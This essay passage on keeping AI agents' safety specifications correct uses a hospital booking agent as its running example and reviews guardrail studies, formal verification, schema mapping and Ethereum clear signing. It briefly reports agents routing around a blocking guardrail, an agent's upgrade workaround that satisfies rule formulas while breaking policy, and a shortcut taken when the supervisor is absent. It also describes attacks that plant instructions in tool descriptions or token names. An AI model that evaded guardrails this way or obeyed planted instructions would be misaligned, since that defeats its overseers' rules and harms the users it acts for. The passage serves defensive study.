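He and colleagues tested Soteria with four models on 207 tasks. The airline and retail tasks came from *τ²-bench*, and the others, from a benchmark called Toolathlon, mostly involved files and documents. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6:

| Share of tasks | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
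|---|---|---|---|
| Completed with no rule broken, Soteria | 88.0% | 90.4% | 18.6% |
| Completed with no rule broken, best alternative | 56.0% | 46.5% | 11.6% |
| Completed with or without broken rules, no guardrail | 64.0% | 53.5% | 30.2% |

Soteria never broke a rule with any of the models, but He and colleagues scored the agents with the same formulas that the monitor enforced, and they corrected some of those formulas while auditing the results. The higher completion rates are therefore stronger evidence that Soteria helps. On the retail tasks, Opus without a plan often gathered all the information it needed and then passed the customer to a human instead of acting.

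The gains also vary considerably. Opus completed more Toolathlon tasks without Soteria than with it, if tasks where it broke rules still count as completed. When He and colleagues ran the airline tasks five times with a smaller model and fewer planning attempts, Soteria averaged 50.8% and the best rival 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Running Opus on an airline task cost about 80 cents with Soteria and 32 cents without it.

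One airline task shows how a formula can differ from the policy it is based on. A customer wanted to cancel two reservations, and an agent without guardrails first upgraded one to business class, which the airline lets customers cancel. The benchmark gave the agent full credit because the final database was correct, but He and colleagues call the upgrade a workaround that the policy doesn't permit. Their formula may permit it, though, because it requires only that an earlier lookup showed business class or some other ground for cancelling. An agent that upgraded the reservation, looked it up again and checked for flights already taken would satisfy both rules on cancellation, and none of the five rules on changing a reservation seems to forbid the upgrade.

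Translating policies into formulas is also hard for language models working alone. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, cites a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. The survey also describes a "verifier tax", based on an experiment in which a guardrail blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly because they found other unsafe routes. Soteria's results suggest that a plan for what to do after a blocked call can reduce this effect. The evidence for the effect comes from a single study, so its size is very uncertain.

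Rules also have to apply to the exact call that the agent finally makes. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and Wang, 2026), a paper from a security company, proposes approving one call at a time, with all its arguments fixed and whatever evidence the policy requires. The system refuses if any of the evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory. Each approval works only once. The hospital could require a check on row 4417 that is less than an hour old, and nobody could use the resulting approval for row 4418. Wu and colleagues add that an approval doesn't show that the evidence is true, that the request reflects what the person really wanted, or that the outcome will be right.

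### Learning rules from danger signals

People can often recognise harm they haven't written a rule against. Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, tested whether a language model could work out the rule from warnings. The model plans a series of moves on a small grid, then receives its score and a list of the dangerous steps. Each warning is a single bit, without a reason or severity. After three attempts, the model rewrites its instructions, which at first are only to reach the target efficiently. It does this for three rounds, and only the instructions carry over between rounds.

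In one grid, a box blocks the way to the goal. Pushing it straight down earns 45 points but leaves it stuck in a corner. This route earns 35 on a second score, which is hidden from the model. Going around and pushing the box sideways earns 43 on both scores. With warnings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a median hidden score of 43 over three runs. It also wrote a rule that entering the box's cell was dangerous from the north and safe from the west. Without warnings, the median hidden score was 35.

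In another grid, a boat race, the model without warnings got worse with practice. Its median hidden score was −10, compared with 20 for a model that never revised its instructions. Gallego concludes that reflecting on reward alone makes agents less safe. But the model without warnings was told "No safety warnings" after every attempt, even the dangerous ones, and this false reassurance may have caused some of the decline.

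The method also had failures. One grid has a shortcut whose visible penalty disappears when a supervisor is absent. Gallego writes that both models learned to avoid the shortcut and scored 41, but the results table gives Claude a median of 25. False warnings on half the harmless steps lowered the hidden score by an average of 15% across the five grids, but by 59% on this one. The method worked better in five written scenarios, such as migrating a database, where both models stopped triggering warnings by the second round.

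In the hospital, nurses could send a warning whenever a cancellation caused trouble, and the agent might learn never to cancel a morning appointment before an infusion. The staff could read this rule and correct it, which they couldn't do with a change to the model's weights. But Gallego computed the warnings from the hidden score, so they arrived at once and missed nothing. A nurse's warning wouldn't come until Tuesday, and only if somebody noticed the problem. Gallego expects missed dangers to do more damage than false alarms but didn't test them. Patients would also have to miss their tests before the agent learned its rules, unless the hospital let it practise on old bookings first.

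### A model of the whole hospital

Labels, contracts and learned rules all rely on somebody's unwritten knowledge of how a database row relates to a patient. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposed writing that connection down as mathematics. Their framework combines a world model, a safety specification that describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

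The hospital's world model might cover treatments, staff, transport and the chance that a patient reads a message. The specification might be that the agent's actions have less than a one in 100,000 chance of delaying an infusion. Before the agent cancelled anything, the verifier would have to prove that the plan stayed within this limit. This resembles Jackson's argument, which derives a requirement from assumptions and a specification, but it adds probabilities and a computer checks the proof.

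It also has the same weakness. If the engineers had built the false assumption about duplicates into the world model, the verifier could have proved that cancelling row 4417 was safe. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Andrew Dickson, 2024) argues more generally that proofs are about models, and that nobody has models of people and their surroundings accurate enough for strong guarantees.

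Dalrymple and colleagues allow for uncertainty by using a set of world models and requiring the proof to hold in all of them. The hospital could include one model in which row 4417 is a duplicate and another in which it is a blood test. The verifier then couldn't prove that the cancellation was safe until the agent had found out which model was right. This protects the patient as long as someone thought to include the second model. But the proof can fail in any model that is added, so an agent with a very cautious set of models might never cancel anything.

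Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up a £59 million programme under Dalrymple, Safeguarded AI, to develop this approach. It originally planned to build mathematical tools for writing world models and specifications, train AI systems to use them, and try the results in areas such as energy. In late 2025 ARIA dropped the plan to fund a separate organisation for the AI training, because general-purpose models were improving so quickly, and put more effort into the tools. That seems reasonable, since language models have become good at writing proofs that a computer can check, as with Lorell's theorem on natural latents, though they can't prove that a hospital works the way its model assumes.

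### A limited set of harms

The specification may not need a complete account of human values. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (Dalrymple, 2022) proposes the *deontic sufficiency hypothesis*, that there is a set of features of possible futures, all understandable to people, that is enough to rule out existential catastrophe. Each feature has a value of zero or less, where zero means that the harm in question doesn't occur. If the hypothesis is right, it is feasible to keep all the features near zero, and doing so would make people reasonably confident that humanity will survive.

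The hypothesis is much weaker than a claim to have specified what people want, because a future could score zero on every feature and still be disappointing. For the hospital, the hypothesis might be that the agent never lengthens a patient's wait for treatment, never discloses a record to someone who doesn't need it, and never changes an appointment without the patient's agreement, though these conditions don't define good care.

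The feasibility condition matters because an agent that does nothing would satisfy all three of the hospital's rules. The world model also has to be able to represent the features. "Lengthens a wait" is fairly easy to define if the model contains treatment times, but "someone who doesn't need it" depends on what each clerk's job requires. Dalrymple's hypothesis concerns catastrophes, and it may be easier to find a short list of features that rules out human extinction than one that rules out everything a patient might reasonably complain about. Nobody has yet produced a list known to be sufficient for either.

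### Whether harm can be fully specified

A common objection to all these methods is that nobody can specify harm completely. The argument has three premises:

1. Whether an action harms somebody depends on more circumstances than anyone can list.
2. A specification prevents only the harms that its authors described.
3. An agent will sometimes cause a harm that they didn't describe.

It concludes that no specification can make an agent safe.

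The first premise is true of the hospital, where a patient may depend on a daughter who can only drive on Tuesdays. But a rule can cover circumstances without listing them. If the agent needs the patient's agreement before it changes an appointment, the patient can refuse because of the daughter, a job or a reason no engineer would have thought of. The hospital has to define what counts as agreement, which is a much shorter task than listing every reason to refuse.

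The second premise holds for specifications that list what is forbidden. A specification can instead list what is allowed and block everything else, including harms that nobody thought of. In Soteria's strict mode, for example, the agent can make only the calls that its plan permits at that point. In an example from He and colleagues, a customer asks the agent to cancel one reservation and look up another. If the agent tries the lookup just before the cancellation, strict mode blocks it, even though the lookup is harmless. Soteria's ordinary mode would allow the lookup because no rule forbids it.

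A weaker form of the third premise is still true, because an allowed action can do harm. Suppose the hospital lets the agent cancel an appointment only after the patient replies "yes" to a message. Patient 208 gets a text saying that the nine o'clock booking looks like a duplicate, assumes the hospital must know, and replies "yes". The agent has followed the specification, but the infusion still can't go ahead. So the argument shows that a specification can't rule out all harm, but the hospital could accept that if the remaining cases were rare enough. It could reduce them by saying in the message what the appointment is for, if its records include this.

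## Keeping the mapping correct as software and meanings change

A correct description of a tool can become wrong without anyone editing it. Suppose the hospital's records system marks each course of infusions "open" or "closed", and nurses close a record once they have treated the patient. Every evening, the agent writes to the family doctor of each patient whose record closed that day to say that the treatment has taken place. In June, an update lets clerks also close a record when a patient transfers to another hospital before treatment. The following week, staff close 200 records, 16 of them for transferred patients. The agent sends 200 letters, including 16 that wrongly say the patient was treated.

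No call fails, because "closed" is still a valid status. The agent still writes only about closed records, and the tests engineers wrote in May still pass because they also assume "closed" means "treated". In Jackson's terms, the agent meets its specification and the requirement hasn't changed, but a domain assumption that was true in May is now false.

Mappings go stale for other reasons too, and some are much easier to notice than others.

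| What changes | Example at the hospital | What the staff notice |
|---|---|---|
| The structure of the data | The update moves `status` to another table | The agent's query fails |
| The meaning of the data | "Closed" now includes transfers | Nothing |
| A tool | The letter tool starts sending a copy to the patient | Nothing, until a patient mentions it |
| The model | The hospital switches to a new language model but keeps a probe trained on the old one | The probe still gives numbers, but they may be meaningless |
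| People's categories | The ward starts counting infusions as late after 20 minutes instead of 30 | Nothing in the software |

When the ward redefines "late", the records are as accurate as before, but the staff want something different. They have to give the agent the new definition, but its model of the world doesn't need to change.

### Repairing a mapping when the schema changes

Database engineers faced this problem long before it arose for AI agents. A *schema* defines a database's tables, their fields and the constraints between them. A *schema mapping* specifies how data in one schema correspond to data in another, so that a program can copy or combine the data. *Mapping Adaptation under Evolving Schemas* (Velegrakis, Miller and Popa, 2003) describes a tool called ToMAS that repairs these mappings after each schema change.

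In their running example, the source database lists projects, grants, contacts, companies and people. The target database lists privately funded projects and the companies that hold them. Slightly simplified, one of the mappings is:

```
for each   p in projects, g in grants,
           s in g.privateSponsors, c in contacts
where      p.source = g.id and s = c.id
there is   t in privateProjects, k in targetCompanies
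where      t.holder = k.name
such that  t.code = p.code and t.sponsor = c.email
```

Every privately funded project must therefore appear in the target with its code and its sponsor's email address. Some company must hold it, but the mapping doesn't specify which one, because nothing in the source links grants to companies.

The source's owner then moves `grants` inside `companies`, so that each company has its own list. ToMAS repairs the mapping as follows:

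1. It looks for mappings that use `grants` and finds only this one.
2. It adds "`o` in `companies`" to the query and replaces `grants` with `o.grants`. The conditions that link projects to grants and sponsors to contacts stay as they were.
3. It follows the source's references from the company it has just added. Each company has a CEO and an owner, and both refer to entries in the list of people.
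4. It fills in what it now can. The target has a field for a company's leader, which the designers had already linked to a person's name. That name could be the CEO's or the owner's.
5. It returns one mapping for each possibility, and a person chooses.

Another mapping in the example already uses the owner as the leader. A person would probably take this as a hint, but ToMAS repairs each mapping separately.

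The alternative is to generate every plausible mapping again and search for the right ones. For one test schema with 159 elements, someone would have to re-enter 15 links between fields and look through 60 candidate mappings. Velegrakis and colleagues measure the work ToMAS saves by comparing the number of mappings it returns with the total of links and candidates. If ToMAS returned five mappings, for example, it would save 1 − 5/75, or about 93% of the work, though the saving shrinks as changes accumulate.

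ToMAS can make these repairs because someone specifies what moved and where. The change to "closed" doesn't alter the schema, so ToMAS would receive the same input as before and return the same mapping, which was correct in May but is wrong in June. No method that uses only the schema can detect this change.

Recording the new meaning in the database might not help either. Suppose the update adds a `reason` field containing "treated" or "transferred". ToMAS doesn't change existing mappings when a schema gains a field, since nothing indicates that the designers want to use it. When a schema loses a field, ToMAS removes the conditions that depend on it and keeps the rest. If the source stopped storing project codes, the repaired mapping would be valid but would no longer copy any codes. If a hospital lost its patients' allergy records this way, it would want an alarm instead of a repair.

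Engineers can sometimes design a database so that a change in what its records mean forces a change in its structure, which software can detect. Suppose the old system had kept closed treatments in their own table, with a constraint that each must refer to an entry in the infusion pump's log. Transferred patients have no such entry, so the June update would have had to remove the constraint, and ToMAS would have found every mapping that relied on that link. This works only for assumptions that somebody thought to write down as constraints. Without the constraint, a language model that read the vendor's release notes might still catch the problem, if the notes mentioned transfers.

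### What a signer sees before approving a transaction

Blockchains have made the translation of low-level actions a public problem, because mistakes are expensive and usually permanent. Ethereum is a shared ledger that also stores programs, called smart contracts. People use a contract by signing a transaction that calls one of its functions, with the help of software or a device called a wallet. To send somebody 100 USDT, a token pegged to the dollar, the wallet signs a call with this data:

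```
a9059cbb
000000000000000000000000 [recipient's address, 40 digits]
0000000000000000000000000000000000000000000000000000000005f5e100
```

The first line identifies the function and the second the recipient. The third gives the amount, 100 tokens, written as 100,000,000 in hexadecimal because the contract counts in millionths of a token. Approving data like this without a translation is called *blind signing*.

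In February 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost $1.4 billion this way. The Lazarus Group, hackers linked to North Korea, tricked the exchange into blind signing a malicious transaction, according to index.vn's *Ethereum Foundation rolls out support for clear signing crypto security solution*. The attackers had tampered with the web page Bybit's staff used to prepare transfers. The page displayed a routine transfer, but the data staff signed replaced the code controlling the wallet.

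Ledger, the hardware wallet maker, introduced an alternative called clear signing in 2023. *ERC-7730* (Castillo, Rein and colleagues, 2024) is still a draft standard for it. For each contract, somebody writes a descriptor, a file that pairs functions with sentences. The entry for the call above pairs `transfer(address to,uint256 value)` with "Send {value} to {to}".

Before using the sentence, the wallet checks that the descriptor covers this contract's address. It then strips the parameter names from the function, hashes what is left, and compares the first four bytes of the hash with the start of the data. If they match, it decodes the recipient and the amount, looks up the token's symbol and decimal places, and replaces the address with a name if a trusted source has one. The wallet then displays "Send 100 USDT to cyberdrk.eth".

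Descriptors can also translate coded values. In one example, a lending contract stores the type of interest rate as 1 or 2, and the descriptor displays "stable" or "variable". Like the entry "closed means treated", this translation becomes false if the contract's developers start using 2 for something else.

Clear signing might have saved Bybit, but only if its staff had refused to sign something they couldn't read. The malicious call was wrapped inside another call, and when a wallet has no descriptor for an inner call, the standard allows the wallet to display only a hash. Bybit's staff would probably have seen a hash or a warning where they expected a transfer.

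Some transactions are processed without a person reading them. On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the largest exchange. *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026) reports that nobody stole Binance's keys. Binance's own systems signed the attackers' transactions, from wallets that pay withdrawals without a person approving each one, so a clearer screen would not have prevented the theft.

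The Binance theft also involved a change in what a signature can do. As Donnelly explains, a signature from a simple wallet used to authorise one payment. In May 2025, Ethereum began letting such wallets delegate their powers to a contract. Tomlin (2026) reports in *How the Binance hack happened on-chain on Ethereum* that the thieves exploited delegation for at least one address and used ordinary transfers for others. If an exchange had written "one signature, one payment" into its security rules, the rule would have become false that May, even if the exchange never changed its own software.

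An AI agent that submits transactions by itself is in a similar position to Binance's payment system. ERC-7730 is meant for programs as well as people, and gives transaction simulators as an example. But Bruikman's *Clear Signing* (2026), which announced the standard's public launch by the Ethereum Foundation and its partners, addressed wallet developers, application developers and security experts, and didn't mention AI agents. An agent could still use descriptors to compare each call with its user's request before signing. It should check the recipient and amount separately instead of relying on the finished sentence, because attackers can hide text in a token's name. In an example from Castillo and colleagues, a token's name contains "to vitalik.eth", which makes a payment appear to go to somebody else. A language model might also follow an instruction hidden in the name.

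### When the code behind a contract or tool changes

The Ethereum Foundation oversees the public registry of descriptors. Anyone can contribute a descriptor, independent reviewers attest to its accuracy, and each wallet decides which reviewers to trust. Castillo and colleagues expect a contract's own developers to write the best descriptors, and they warn that attackers will try to add misleading ones. They recommend that registries verify who submitted each file and keep a public change history that nobody can secretly alter.

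A descriptor written in good faith can also go out of date. Developers can't edit a contract once it is on the blockchain, so many put a *proxy* at a fixed address, which passes calls on to a second contract that they can replace. The descriptor belongs to the proxy's address. If an upgrade renames a function or changes its parameters, the standard says that developers should update the descriptor and wallets should use the latest version. If the developers forget, the first four bytes of the call no longer match any function in the descriptor. The wallet should then display a fallback such as "Unknown function", which makes the failure visible, as with the moved `status` column.

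Suppose an upgrade leaves `deposit(uint256 amount)` as it is but makes the contract lock all deposits for a year. The four bytes still match, and the wallet still displays "Deposit 100 USDT". The standard's advice on proxies covers changes to the interface but not changes in the code's behavior. *Add clear signing to your protocol with ERC-7730*, a guide for developers, recommends putting the contract's version in the descriptor's file name if there are several. This helps people distinguish the files, but a wallet can't determine from it which code the proxy currently uses.

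A stricter wallet could record which code the reviewers had examined and warn the user if the proxy pointed to anything else. But even a harmless bug fix would then trigger warnings until somebody reviewed it. Reviews could take a while, since Sourcify's *Introduction to ERC-7730* says it is already hard to scale the system to millions of contracts.

Agents' tools can change in the same way. Suppose the hospital approves an outside company's letter-sending tool after reading its description. The company can later change the description, and the new version will become part of the model's prompt. A malicious company could add an instruction to attach the patient's full file to every letter. Security researchers often call this attack a rug pull.

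The hospital can defend itself by saving the description it approved and blocking the tool if the description changes, until someone has read the new version. It can't do this with the code, which runs on the company's computers. An unchanged description is also weak evidence that the code still matches it, because Shi and colleagues found mismatches in about 10% of the tools they examined. The hospital can limit the damage by giving the tool only a name, an address and the text of the letter, so it has no file to send.

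### Versions, outcome tests and expiry dates

The hospital could ask its suppliers to put a version number on every tool contract and have the agent stop when the number indicates a significant change. The hospital would then have to decide which changes are significant. Castillo and colleagues give a precise rule for versioning their descriptor format. A minor version may accept descriptors that the previous version would have rejected, while a major version rejects some that used to be valid. Wallets must refuse a descriptor written for a major version they don't support.

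By this rule, the June update is minor, because every record that was valid in May is still valid. That is right for someone who writes records, but the letter-sending agent reads them and draws conclusions. For a reader, a change is major if it makes a conclusion false, and "closed" no longer implies "treated". A contract for an agent should list the conclusions that the agent may draw from each status, so that the vendor can check them before an update.

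This depends on the vendor noticing the change. Clerks might also start closing the records of transferred patients on their own initiative, without a software update or new version number.

An outcome test can detect a change that nobody announced. The hospital could count how many closed records have no matching entry in the pump's log. If ordinary errors leave 1% of treated patients without an entry, the count would be about 2 out of 200 in a normal week and about 18 in the first week after the update, which should be enough to make someone investigate. The count is also worth checking after the hospital replaces its language model. The count would miss a change that affected both records, so a nurse should still call a few patients.

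Expiry dates help catch changes in assumptions that are too expensive to test every week. Each entry in the mapping gets a date after which the agent may not use it until a named person has confirmed it. A change is equally likely at any time between reviews, so on average it goes unnoticed for half the interval. With 16 false letters a week, a review every three months would let through about 100 of them on average, and a monthly review about 35. The hospital can weigh that difference against the cost of eight more reviews a year.

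Wu and colleagues' system would refuse a call if the evidence for it was out of date, but an agent can still misunderstand current data. It could read "closed" one second before sending the letter and be wrong about what the word means.

### Whether any fixed specification stays adequate

*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) argues that no fixed representation of human values is enough to keep a capable, autonomous AI aligned. Spizzirri traces the problem to "closure", the moment when a specification stops updating from the process it governs. In this view, retraining a model on newer preferences only replaces "one dead snapshot with a fresher dead snapshot", because the system pursues a fixed target until the next update. The same criticism would apply to regular reviews, including the hospital's monthly review.

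The argument combines three ideas from philosophy, beginning with Hume's point that facts alone don't entail what anyone ought to do. A person who prefers one answer to another may be acting on a deep conviction, a whim or a misunderstanding, and a record of the choice looks the same in each case. That is a good reason not to infer a hospital's aims from its clerks' behaviour, but the staff can state that a doctor should receive a letter only if the treatment took place. Spizzirri would say that they have assumed a value instead of deriving it from data, which is true, but a hospital is entitled to do that.

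Isaiah Berlin argued that some values, such as liberty and equality, can't be measured on a common scale. If Berlin is right, no utility function can represent them all, since it would have to rank every outcome. An AI could keep several objectives separate, but Spizzirri points out that it must still choose a single action, which means weighing the objectives, choosing arbitrarily or asking a person every time. Asking every time would be impractical, but an agent needs to ask only when its objectives conflict. The hospital can rule out reporting untreated patients as treated without ranking privacy against speed.

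The third idea is an extension of the frame problem, which concerns how a system can tell what its actions change and what they leave alone. Spizzirri argues that any fixed encoding of values won't fit situations that the AI itself creates. For example, engineers might train a model to be transparent by giving clear explanations. If the model later learns to give clear explanations that don't reflect its reasoning, "transparent" could mean either that its explanations are clear or that they reflect its reasoning, and the training never distinguished the two.

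This could easily happen at the hospital, where clerks who noticed that closing a record triggers a letter might leave some records open to avoid sending it. "Open" would then no longer mean that the patient is waiting. But a few such examples don't show that every encoding will fail, or how soon. A rule to ask the ward's senior nurse what "closed" currently means is also a fixed encoding, and it should last much longer than any particular answer. Spizzirri objects to a similar proposal, to encode a procedure for working out values, because the procedure has to be specified too. That is true, but a procedure that lasts ten years is far easier to maintain than a definition that lasts a few months.

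Spizzirri also argues that the usual remedies undermine one another as long as the specification is closed. Collecting more data about people's choices works only if those choices reflect stable, consistent values, which pluralism rules out. Keeping several objectives separate works only if each keeps its meaning, which the frame problem prevents. And new data can't show which objectives are right, because of Hume's gap. These conflicts are serious for a complete and permanent account of human values, but less so for a short list of requirements that people can amend.

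Spizzirri concedes much of this. The paper doesn't claim to prove that every closed approach must fail, and it accepts that closed specifications are often adequate for limited tools that people monitor. The hospital's agent fits that description fairly well. The paper's evidence about more autonomous systems comes from experiments in which models with tools pursued misaligned goals more often than ordinary evaluations predicted. But those experiments didn't compare closed systems with open ones, so they can't show that closure was the cause.

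The proposed alternative is an "open" system that continuously revises its values and concepts through its dealings with people. Spizzirri admits that nobody knows whether this is achievable, that the system's values might drift or be manipulated, and that "open specification" may be only a placeholder for a solution. The hospital has a more immediate reason for caution, because an agent that kept revising its idea of "treated" to match how clerks close records would have concluded in June that a patient who transfers has been treated. The staff need the agent to update what it infers from "closed" while keeping their meaning of "treated".
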